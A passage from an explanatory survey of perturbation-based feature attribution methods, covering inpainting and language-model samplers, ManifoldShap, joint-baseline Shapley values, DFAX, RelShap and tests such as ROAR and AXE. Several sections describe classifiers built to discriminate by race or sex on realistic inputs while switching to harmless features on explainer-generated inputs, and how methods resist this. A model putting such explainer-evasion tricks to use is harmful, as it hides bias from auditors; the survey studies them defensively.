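FIDO can also search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. Chang and colleagues preferred to search for pixels to keep, because a score can fall for irrelevant reasons, such as an odd texture that raises the score of one of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred removal, because keeping only the object requires the inpainting network to generate a background from it, which the network was not trained to do. In tests on 50 photographs of birds, the generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks.

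Agarwal and Nguyen put the same network into three existing methods and changed only how the removed parts were filled in. The methods were occlusion with a sliding patch, LIME, and MP2, their simplified version of a method that searches for the smallest area to blur. They drew a box around each map's highlighted area and counted how often this box overlapped too little with the annotators' box.

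| Method | Error with usual filling | Error with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding grey patch | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| MP2 (blur) | 24.4% | 24.03% |

Infill reduced the error slightly in all three cases. A box around the entire photograph has an error of about 39 per cent, so the sliding patch, even with infill, was no better than no explanation. The original version of MP2 had an error of 29.35 per cent, so simplifying the search reduced the error far more than the inpainting network did.

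The infilling network's effect on the samples is clearer. When Agarwal and Nguyen placed a large patch outside the object, the predicted probability changed by 0.09 on average if the patch was grey and by 0.04 if it was infilled. Infilling also made LIME's maps more consistent over repeated runs. With grey patches, the classifier often gives the original class a probability near zero whichever patches LIME removes, so the regression has little variation to fit. For photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, however, ordinary LIME was mostly more consistent.

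*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) kept FIDO's search but argued that generated infill constrains the result too much. It replaced the infill with knockoffs, which are artificial features that have the same correlations as the originals but carry no additional information about the label.

### Diffusion models

Most recent work fills removed regions with diffusion models, guided by the visible part of the image and often by a text prompt. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies this kind of infill to wildlife research and lists earlier uses in medicine, such as replacing a lesion with healthy tissue. The absence of a lesion has a definite meaning, because a doctor can ask what the classifier would have predicted for the same scan without it.

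Large holes are still difficult to fill realistically. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used the model Stable Diffusion to replace important regions with content from the classifier's second-choice class. It limited the holes to half of the image, because with larger ones the model often added another object of that class. It also removed whole patches, since Stable Diffusion fills scattered single pixels poorly. LIME and KernelSHAP routinely remove more than half of an image, so many of their samples would be hard to fill with a generator. *IS-Diff* (2025) reports that its own diffusion model and other leading ones usually fail when only a sliver of an object is visible.

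When more of the object is visible, the generator may restore it. *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models* (2025) uses this tendency to find the full outline of partly hidden objects. An explainer, however, needs the removed part to stay missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed part of the freight car, their network redrew it, and the probability fell less than it had with a grey patch. A user could conclude that this part hardly matters, even if the classifier depends on it.

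The generator can affect the result in other ways. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes and measures how much vision-language models' descriptions change. Part of that change could come from what the generator, Nano Banana 2, puts in the hole or from edits it makes elsewhere in the picture. To check the first possibility, the study recreated every picture with an older type of inpainting network, and the gap between humans and models remained. This supports the overall finding, although explanations of individual pictures could still differ between generators.

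### When the context gives the word away

Yi and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues took the idea of averaging over possible replacements from images to text, in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020). The replacements come from a masked language model such as BERT, which learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. To remove word $t$ from sentence $x$, the method averages the classifier's output over the candidate words $w$, weighted by how likely the language model considers them:

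$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus t})=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{\setminus t})\;p(c\mid x_{\setminus t},w).$$

The sentence stays fluent and only one word changes. BERT is pretrained on other text, so the user doesn't need the classifier's training data.

The restoration problem is easy to see in an invented example. Suppose a sentiment classifier only looks for a few harsh words. It gives a review a 95 per cent probability of being negative if the review contains "terrible", "awful" or "bad", and 20 per cent otherwise. It has to explain this review:

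*I fell asleep twice, and the acting was terrible.*

Deleting "terrible" lowers the probability from 95 to 20 per cent, so the word gets all 75 points of credit. A masked language model that fills the gap instead also reads the first half of the sentence, and might give "terrible", "awful" and "bad" a combined probability of 90 per cent and words such as "great" the other 10. The average output is then $0.9\times95+0.1\times20=87.5$, so "terrible" gets only 7.5 points, even though it is the only word the classifier used. The other words get none, because "terrible" is still there when the method replaces them.

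The shorter review "The acting was terrible" provides less context for predicting the removed word. If the three harsh words have a combined probability of 40 per cent, the average is 50 and "terrible" gets 45 points. The classifier treats both reviews the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the language model.

Shapley values would recover some of the lost credit because computing them also involves removing the first half of the sentence. Suppose the average output is 50 when the first half and the last word are missing. The last word then adds 45 points if it is added first and 7.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 26.25. The first half gets 18.75 even though the classifier ignores it, which can happen with any conditional Shapley value.

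*Double Trouble* (2021) is a critique devoted to this way of explaining text classifiers.

### Samples written by large language models

A large language model can rewrite several words at once. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write the samples for LIME, so they can include new words, whereas ordinary LIME can only delete words. LLiMe uses the classifier's predictions to guide the writing so that the samples cover all the classes. It also suggests the edits that would do most to change the decision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), reports better results than well-known competitors on three measures of explanation quality.

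When a language model rewrites text freely, it is hard to tell which change mattered. The model could turn the review above into "I dozed off twice, and the performances were dreadful". The probability falls by 75 points because the harsh-word classifier doesn't detect "dreadful". But the rewrite changes three things, and if they changed together in every sample, LIME's surrogate would split the credit about equally between "fell asleep", "acting" and "terrible", as it can with age and employment.

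*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the rewriting. For each sample, it selects which words to mask, and the language model must fill those gaps and copy every other word exactly. A single prompt requests 20 samples of two kinds.

- For ten neutral samples, the prompt asks for words that suit the context and keep the predicted label.
- For ten boundary samples, it asks for words that push the prediction towards a different label. It forbids synonyms for important words, because a language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great".

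LIME-LLM then runs the classifier on the samples and fits a weighted linear surrogate as usual. Each sample's weight depends on the share of words it has in common with the original text and on how similar the two are in meaning.

Boundary samples directly address restoration, but they make the credit depend on the mix of samples. For the harsh-word classifier, a neutral sample might replace "terrible" with "awful" and keep the output at 95, while a boundary sample replaces it with "great" and lowers the output to 20. If the two kinds mask the word equally often, its coefficient is about 37.5 points. It would be 0 with only neutral samples and 75 with only boundary samples. The surrogate can't distinguish the two kinds of replacement because its data record only that the word was masked.

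Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT-based classifiers, using 50 correctly classified sentences from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains sentences for judging grammar, and they used only the ungrammatical ones. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The table gives the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

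| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, and even beats Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the inside of the classifier. Mihaila and colleagues emphasise the improvement over LIME, which is 135 per cent on CoLA. But LIME scores far below random guessing there. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, more than LIME-LLM achieves. SHAP is therefore a better comparison, and LIME-LLM beats it by 0.05 on CoLA and by up to 0.15 on SST-2. On a second measure, which depends more on whether the top-ranked words are marked, SHAP beats LIME-LLM on SST-2 by 0.455 to 0.425.

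The human marks, like the marked hair in POMELO's test, show what matters to people, not to the classifier. LIME-LLM preferentially masks words its language model predicts will matter, such as strong sentiment words, and Mihaila and colleagues refined its prompts on separate examples with marked words. Some of its agreement with the annotators may therefore come from the language model's knowledge of language rather than from the classifier's behaviour.

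The scores vary with the language model, even when the classifiers and sentences stay the same. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching to GPT-4.1 lowers the score on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578, while switching to Gemini 3 Flash raises the score on HateXplain to 0.659. Combining the two kinds of weight did not always work best, although Mihaila and colleagues say it consistently does. Word overlap alone did better on CoLA, scoring 0.622, and similarity of meaning alone did better on SST-2, scoring 0.697.

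A prompt can't guarantee that a boundary sample will change the prediction. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of editing a text to change a classifier's output. Language models wrote the most natural texts but often failed to change the output, while older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals succeeded more often. In LIME-LLM, such a failure is still useful because it shows that the classifier doesn't respond to a change that a reader would notice.

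### Data and running costs

A pretrained generator can stand in for the classifier's training data only if it was trained on similar material. Agarwal and Nguyen downloaded inpainting networks that were each trained on the same photographs as the classifier they helped to explain. For LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues used 50 training examples from each dataset to refine the prompts. They warn that the generated samples may be worse for dialects, specialised subjects and languages with little available text.

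Infill also requires running a generator for every sample. The inpainting network that Agarwal and Nguyen used takes 0.2 seconds per image on a GPU, which comes to more than three minutes for LIME's 1,000 samples. Diffusion models are slower still, according to *IS-Diff*. With Claude, LIME-LLM took 58 minutes for 150 sentences, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls to a language model and 11 hours for the same sentences. LIME-LLM keeps its running time down by using very few samples, but 20 samples can't separate the effects of all the words in a long sentence without a strong penalty on the surrogate.

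In the same comparison, LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the HateXplain posts. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that the language model's safety filters blocked the toxic paraphrases. Moderators who relied on LLiMe to justify removing such posts would have no explanation for most of them.

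## Staying on real data without a learned generator

Checking whether an input is plausible is easier than generating a plausible one. Some methods create inputs as KernelSHAP or LIME would, then discard the implausible ones or give them less weight. Other methods explain a prediction using only real rows, apply known rules about the data, or train models to accept partial inputs.

### Discarding unrealistic inputs

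Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, present ManifoldShap, which sets the kept features as KernelSHAP does but averages only over inputs inside a region $\mathcal Z$ that the user considers realistic:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\mathbb 1(X\in\mathcal Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]}{\mathbb P(X\in\mathcal Z\mid do(X_S=x_S))}.$$

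The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 for inputs in $\mathcal Z$ and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the share of composed inputs that are in $\mathcal Z$. If the interventions change only the model's inputs, the user can delete KernelSHAP's composed rows that are outside $\mathcal Z$ and average the model's outputs on the rest.

In the loan example, suppose $\mathcal Z$ contains everyone who started work at 16 or later. For the coalition with only employment, KernelSHAP gives all four background applicants 20 years of work. A would have started at four and B at ten, so ManifoldShap drops them and averages the scores of C and D, which gives 55, as before. For the coalition with only age, D becomes a 45-year-old with 30 years of employment, who would have started at 15. Dropping D, the highest scorer, lowers the value from 45 to 33.3, and lowers that of age and income together from 65 to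 60. The Shapley values become 23.6 for income, 16.1 for employment and −4.7 for age, compared with KernelSHAP's 22.5, 12.5 and 0.

The model ignores age, but age still gets credit because it helps determine which rows ManifoldShap drops. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets zero credit if $\mathcal Z$ is a box, meaning that it limits each feature separately, and if the ignored feature always stays within its limits. But a box can't exclude the 24-year-old with 20 years of employment, since each value is ordinary on its own. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the regions the method is meant for, which exclude impossible combinations. Taufiq and colleagues reply that a model that ignores age can agree throughout $\mathcal Z$ with one that uses it, so requiring zero credit would also be misleading.

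When two features are always equal, only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) are realistic. ManifoldShap then gives each feature 0.25 whatever the constant $c$ is, as the conditional value function does. If the realistic region contains every composed input, ManifoldShap gives the same values as KernelSHAP. Taufiq and colleagues describe the method as a compromise between the two, and acknowledge that it reflects the model's use of each feature less accurately when the realistic region is thin.

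### Deciding what is realistic

ManifoldShap needs an estimate of $\mathcal Z$ but no generator. One way to estimate $\mathcal Z$ is to train a classifier to distinguish real rows from rows with randomly altered features. Another is to estimate the data's density and keep the inputs whose density is above a threshold, chosen so that the region contains, say, 99.9 per cent of real data. A variational autoencoder can estimate the density, in which case it is used to score inputs instead of generating them.

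A kernel density estimate is simpler, but its squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ rows and $d$ features. Halving that error takes about three times as much data with two features and 64 times as much with 20. Many composed inputs may also fall outside the region, in which case a version that redraws until one falls inside can be slow.

In return, the method guarantees that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their coalition values also differ by at most $\delta$, however different the models are elsewhere. Conditional values lack this guarantee if even 0.1 per cent of the data lies outside $\mathcal Z$, because the models' outputs there can be arbitrarily large.

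Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. ManifoldShap ranked the second feature higher for 4 per cent of 500 inputs, compared with more than 30 per cent for exact conditional Shapley values and none for marginal ones. They then made the model depend on the second feature in the sparse region that holds only 0.1 per cent of the data. Marginal values now ranked that feature first for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10 per cent.

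Another experiment used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs, those inside $\mathcal Z$. Outside $\mathcal Z$, the classifier switched to two invented columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first, while marginal and conditional Shapley values ranked an invented column first more often than race. However, the classifier switched at the boundary of the same region that ManifoldShap used, whereas a real attacker could place the switch slightly inside the explainer's estimate of that region, where ManifoldShap's guarantee offers no protection.

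### Multiplying by the density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying each output by the density of the input that produced it. Their joint-baseline value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a baseline and $p$ is the joint density. An input that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing. A second version averages over many baselines.

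The density comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish real data from artificial noise. If the classifier gives an input the probability $q$ of being real, the input's density is $q/(1-q)$ times its density under the noise. An output of 0.5 means the input is as common in the data as in the noise, and 0.9 means it is nine times as common. For images from 50 classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for training a surrogate regression to estimate conditional values.

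Yeh and colleagues prove that only this function satisfies their set of conditions, which resemble Shapley's but apply to the model and the density together. One condition requires the value to be proportional to the density. That condition alone excludes conditional averages, which stay the same if every density doubles, so the uniqueness result is only as persuasive as that condition.

| Property | ManifoldShap | Joint baseline |
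|---|---|---|
| The credits add up to | $f(x)$ minus the average output inside $\mathcal Z$ | $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$ |
| Credits for a sum of models are the sums of the credits | Yes, for the same region | Yes, for the same density |
| Interchangeable features get equal credit | If they are also interchangeable in the data and the region | If they are also interchangeable in the density and the baseline |
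| An ignored feature gets no credit | If the region is a suitable box | If the density doesn't depend on it either |

The first row of the table points to the main objection, which is that the joint-baseline credits explain $f\cdot p$ instead of $f$. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves

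$$f(x)\,p(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp(-x_2^2/2).$$

The only feature the model uses gets no credit, and the other feature gets all of it. Similarly, if a loan model gave everyone 50 points, some features would still get non-zero credit because they make the applicant more typical than the baseline.

Yeh and colleagues' results on images fit this objection. They removed the most important pixels first and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. The joint-baseline method did better than ordinary baseline Shapley values when the curve plotted the product of the model's output and the density (0.207 against 0.27), but worse when it plotted the output alone (0.549 against 0.504).

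The joint-baseline method resists manipulation. On census data, Yeh and colleagues changed how a biased network used sex in sparse regions, while leaving over 99 per cent of its test predictions the same. The credit for sex became negative under the marginal methods and fell by more than half under two conditional methods, but it fell only slightly under the joint-baseline method. For one of the conditional methods, however, they altered the explainer's surrogate, which an outside attacker might not be able to do.

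### Weighting by an inlier score

Methods other than SHAP can also discount unrealistic inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses anomaly detection to give each altered input an inlier score, which approximates the probability that the input came from the original data distribution. The paper adds this score to occlusion, LIME and RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and credits each pixel with the average output when that pixel is visible. The score is meant to reduce the effect of predictions that are overconfident because the input is unfamiliar. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) presents a module for the same purpose.

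In LIME, the inlier score affects how much each sample counts when the surrogate is fitted. The 31-year-olds in the earlier example, one with eight years of employment and the other with 32, had the same weight. With an accurate inlier score, the first would keep most of that weight and the second almost none.

But weighting can't create realistic samples. If every sample contains grey patches, the score can only favour the least unusual ones. Occlusion produces just one altered image per patch, so there is no more realistic version to favour. For tables, the samples that keep their weight are those in which age and employment rise together, so LIME again has trouble separating their effects.

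### Explaining from real rows alone

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Xinpeng Li and Kai Ming Ting require a valid attribution to use an unmodified dataset, which rules out composed inputs. This excludes KernelSHAP and LIME, but not every variant of LIME. DLIME, for example, clusters the training data and fits its surrogate to the real rows in a cluster near the input.

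Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, fits no surrogate. It runs the classifier once on every row and divides the rows into those with the same predicted class as the input and those with a different one. For each feature $s$, it compares how common the input's value is in the two groups:

$$I(x^*,s\mid X)=K^s\bigl(x^*\mid X_{\{y^*\}}\bigr)-K^s\bigl(x^*\mid X\setminus X_{\{y^*\}}\bigr).$$

Here $y^*$ is the predicted class of the input $x^*$, $X_{\{y^*\}}$ contains the rows with that prediction, and $K^s$ is a kernel density estimate for feature $s$ alone. The method needs no further access to the classifier, so it can also work from a table of recorded decisions.

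Comparing one column at a time can't show which columns the classifier uses. In the earlier loan population, half of the applicants have long employment, and 80 per cent of these earn enough, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If the lender approves scores of at least 50, everyone with enough income passes and everyone else fails, so employment makes no difference. But 80 per cent of approved applicants and 20 per cent of rejected ones have long employment. With yes-or-no columns and a narrow kernel, DFAX gives an approved applicant a score of 1 for income and 0.6 for long employment.

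It can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two attributes are independent, half of people have each one, and a classifier approves people who have exactly one of them. Each attribute is then as common among approved people as among rejected ones, so both get a score of zero.

Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They recorded the predicted probability as they replaced features with random values (deletion) and as they restored them (insertion), starting with the most important features each time. The comparison included DLIME but not LIME.

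| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

DFAX has a clear lead, and it was also fastest on the three datasets used to measure running time. But the test replaces each feature with an independent random value, so it scores explanations by the classifier's behaviour on the kind of input that Li and Ting's definition excludes. They defend using such inputs to evaluate finished explanations, though not to build them. They also used the same two scores, on separate validation data, to choose every method's settings. The results show that DFAX finds features whose replacement changes the output, but not that it describes the classifier's behaviour on real data.

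### Applying known rules

Sometimes the database already contains a rule for which combinations of values are realistic, so this doesn't have to be estimated. One such rule is a functional dependency, where the value of one column determines the value of another. In an example from *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), a loan applicant's age determines their life stage. KernelSHAP can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older", although the table contains no such person.

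RelShap collects such rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table and the data. It adds to each coalition every feature that the kept ones determine, then fills the remaining columns from background rows. If age determines life stage, the coalitions {age} and {age, life stage} have the same value, so RelShap calculates it only once. In the loan example, the credit for life stage falls from 0.23 under KernelSHAP to zero, and age becomes the most important feature.

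Lee and colleagues work out the effect for a linear model with two features. We can read $x_1$ as a pay grade from 1 to 8, with all grades equally common, and $x_2=\lceil x_1/2\rceil$ as a pay band that covers two grades. If the model is $f=2x_1+10x_2$, an employee at grade 7 is in band 4 and has a prediction of 54. The average prediction is 34, which leaves 20 points to divide between the two features.

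KernelSHAP values the grade alone at $2\times7+10\times2.5=39$, because it draws the band from all employees. RelShap looks up band 4 and gets the full 54. Both value the band alone at $2\times4.5+10\times4=49$, because a band doesn't determine a single grade. RelShap's credit for the grade is therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(54-34)+\tfrac12(54-49)=12.5,$$

and the band gets the other 7.5.

| Treatment of the absent feature | Grade | Band |
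|---|---|---|
| Independent draws (KernelSHAP) | 5 | 15 |
| Grade determines band (RelShap) | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Exact conditional distribution | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Each feature identifies the other | 10 | 10 |

In general, the rule moves half of the band's marginal credit to the grade. Anyone who accepts Janzing and colleagues' argument would object to this, because the model still multiplies the band by ten.

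The example also still includes some impossible inputs. When the calculation keeps only band 4, it draws from all eight grades, six of which don't belong to that band. Lee and colleagues' formal definition allows only inputs that satisfy every rule, which would limit the draws to grades 7 and 8 and give the exact conditional result. But their algorithm adds a feature only when the rules force a single value.

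One test of RelShap used a model that depended only on age for valid inputs, but also on life stage when the two didn't match. RelShap always ranked age first, however strong the effect of life stage was. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap sometimes ranked life stage first, because about 5 per cent of their coalitions still broke the rule that age and life stage must match, compared with 31.8 per cent for KernelSHAP. The reported figure of zero for RelShap is hard to reconcile with the pay example, because keeping life stage and drawing age freely would also break the rule.

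In tests on nine ordinary tabular datasets, on average 64 to 74 per cent of the coalitions in standard Shapley calculations broke at least one functional dependency. Finding these dependencies took at most 12 seconds for seven of the datasets and about eight minutes for the slowest.

Rules inferred from a small table can be false. In our four background rows, no two applicants have the same age, income or employment record, so each column appears to determine the others. If the applicant's own row is also in the table and RelShap uses these rules, all three features get equal credit, as they did with Sundararajan and Najmi's averages over matching rows. Lee and colleagues therefore ask users to check the rules first.

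An optional mode that traces rows back to the original database has a similar weakness, even when the rules are correct. If only one applicant is 35, keeping age also recovers that person's employment status and total transactions. The explanation then attributes the entire prediction to age only because age identifies the applicant.

### Training models on partial inputs

Shapley regression values, which Lipovetsky and Conklin introduced in 2001, use the usual Shapley formula but take each coalition's value from a separate model trained on those features alone. A model trained only on employment, for example, can make a prediction without anyone filling in age or income. Li and Ting accept this method under their definition because each model receives only real values, but they consider it computationally infeasible.

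Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would explain a family of models, and only the one trained on all the features is in use. Suppose a programming error makes a bank's model ignore employment. A new model trained on employment alone would still learn how employment relates to repayment, so employment would get credit for a prediction in which it played no part. Retraining measures how useful each feature is to a given training procedure. That can help a bank decide which information to collect, but it won't reveal the error.

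Masked training needs only one model. During training, the developer hides random features in each example and marks them as missing, but keeps the correct answer the same. The model learns to predict from the remaining features, so an input with only employment resembles its training examples. An explainer can then hide features in the same way, without a background sample or a generator.

Hase and colleagues proposed this kind of training for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They compared five ways of removing features and found that some produce less familiar inputs than others. Even with familiar inputs, an explanation method must still choose which words to credit. On six text datasets, a local search was the only method they tested that consistently beat random search.

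Masked training is an option only for someone who controls how the model is trained. If a bank adapts an existing model in this way, the model's predictions for complete applications may change, and the explanation will describe the adapted model. A surrogate regression avoids this by training a separate network to predict the original model's outputs.

Even if the bank used masked training from the start, the explanation might not show what the model uses when it has the complete application. A well-trained model learns to use employment as a substitute for missing income, even if it ignores employment whenever income is present. The explanation then credits employment for the information it carries about income, as conditional Shapley values do.

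## Checking a sampler and the explanations it yields

A sampler can produce convincing inputs and still lead to a misleading explanation. In the invented film review, the language model's replacements fitted the sentence well, but "terrible" lost most of its credit because the language model could predict the word from its context. Unrealistic inputs can also lead to a correct explanation. KernelSHAP creates a 24-year-old with 20 years of employment and still correctly shows that the loan model ignores age. Users therefore need to test the samples and the explanation separately.

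### Are the samples realistic?

One way to test a sampler is to train a classifier to tell real rows from sampled ones. The tester takes applicants who were not in the sampler's training data, keeps a randomly chosen coalition of each applicant's features and uses the sampler to fill in the rest. If the sampler draws from the true conditional distribution, the completed rows follow the same distribution as real rows, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50% on new cases. A sampler may work well for small coalitions but badly for large ones, so it helps to record the classifier's accuracy for each coalition size.

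The applicants must not come from the sampler's training data, because a sampler that has memorised that data could use an applicant's kept values to restore the original values of the other features. The completed row would then pass the test even though the sampler had removed nothing.

A second test, held-out likelihood, measures how probable the sampler considers the values that $n$ new applicants really have:

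$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\hat p\,(x^i_{\bar S}\mid x^i_S).$$

A higher score is better. The test only works for samplers that can calculate a density, such as Gaussian models, copulas and normalizing flows, which rules out an inpainting network that returns a single infill.

The third test, coverage, checks whether the sampler's 90 per cent ranges contain the real values 90 per cent of the time. The tester should check this within groups, because the overall figure can be correct even when the ranges are wrong for one group. If the ranges contain the real value for 94 per cent of typical applicants but only 14 per cent of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data, the overall figure is still 90 per cent.

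A sampler can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that 1 per cent of applicants are self-employed and that a sampler never generates them but is otherwise perfect. When it generates whole applicants, the best possible classifier can tell them from real ones only 50.5 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 test rows that accuracy could easily be due to chance. A likelihood test detects the fault if the test data include even one self-employed applicant, because the sampler gives that applicant a density of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

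Likelihood has a different weakness because it can score a sampler highly even when most of its samples are garbage. A sampler that produces garbage 99% of the time and draws from the true distribution otherwise still gives every real row at least a hundredth of its true density, so its log-likelihood is at most $\log 100\approx4.6$ below a perfect sampler's. That difference is tiny for a photograph, whose log density sums contributions from thousands of pixels, but a classifier would spot the garbage immediately.

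A sampler can have correct coverage for each column and still produce unrealistic combinations of values. When only income is kept, for example, it could draw age and employment from the right ranges but independently of each other, and so produce the 24-year-old veteran again.

None of these tests measures the locality that POMELO requires, and none scores the coalition values themselves, as $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ does.

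### Deletion tests

Researchers most often check an explanation with a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features first, as in the comparison of DFAX with other methods. Sarpong and Commey describe two shorter versions that are common for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept.

These tests also have the off-manifold problem, because they have to put something in place of the removed features. In the example with two features that are always equal, suppose the test replaces a deleted feature with 0. The models with $c=0$ and $c=-4$ give identical outputs on all real data, including an output of 1 for (1,1), but the test favors different explanations for them. If $c=0$, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output to 0 and deleting $x_2$ leaves it at 1, so an explanation that ranks $x_1$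 first scores better. If $c=-4$, deleting $x_1$ still gives 0, but deleting $x_2$ gives −3, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first scores better.

The choice of replacement can also favour a particular explainer. Sarpong and Commey define a common score called infidelity as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ contains the credits. The score is the squared error when the credits predict the effect of the change. The best possible credits are therefore a least-squares fit to the model's outputs on the changed inputs, which is close to what LIME calculates.

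*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to any score that measures fidelity in a synthetic neighbourhood. The score favours LIME when the test uses squared error and Gaussian noise, the model's gradient as the noise shrinks, and SHAP when the test replaces features with their averages. A realistic sampler doesn't remove this bias, because an explanation still has an advantage when it is tested with the sampler used to produce it, as in the tests of POMELO.

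### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining the model before measuring the effect of removing pixels. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes a set share of each image's pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with pixels removed, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information and not unfamiliar inputs. They repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels. In a trial on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the test began to remove informative ones.

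Tests that remove features and retrain the model can miss the importance of redundant features. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. A correct explanation of a model that uses only $x_1$ would then look wrong, because the retrained model can learn from a redundant $x_2$. Shapley regression values have the same weakness.

ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, so the study used the much smaller CIFAR-10.

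ROAR results can depend on how smooth an explanation looks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on several methods, including its own, InputIBA. InputIBA did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A likely reason is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't guess a whole missing patch. Smoothing a map therefore improves its score without adding information about the model.

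With the masked training that Hase and colleagues proposed for text, one classifier can be used for every deletion test, which avoids most of the retraining. But if the classifier in use was trained only on complete texts, the test is still run on a different model.

### Testing explanations on real rows

Rawal and colleagues propose a principle they call on-manifold evaluation, which says that an explanation's score should not change when the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes. Their test, AXE, satisfies this principle by using only real rows. For each applicant, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ rows most similar to the applicant in those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision for the applicant by a vote among the model's decisions for these rows. The AXE score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is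 correct.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points, centred at (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2), and a model whose output depends only on whether the first feature is positive. For the point (2,2), neighbours in the first feature all share its label, so an explanation that ranks this feature first scores about 1. Neighbours in the second feature have mixed labels, so the opposite ranking scores about 0.5. A test that adds noise to the top-ranked feature gives both explanations a score of zero until the noise is wide enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the perturbed points lie outside the clusters.

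They also tested AXE on ten models that discriminate by race or sex on realistic inputs but switch to harmless features on the inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. They constructed honest explanations, which ranked the protected feature first, and false ones, which ranked a harmless feature first. AXE scored the honest explanations higher for all ten models, giving them at least 0.95 and the false ones 0.68 to 0.77. Of two tests that add noise to features, one failed for three of the models and the other for seven.

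However, AXE measures how well features predict the model's decisions, so it shares the main weakness of conditional Shapley values. If two features are always equal and the model uses only one, both get a perfect score. An explanation that named a close proxy for race instead of race would pass. AXE also ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the output, because it ranks features only by the size of their credit.

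### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

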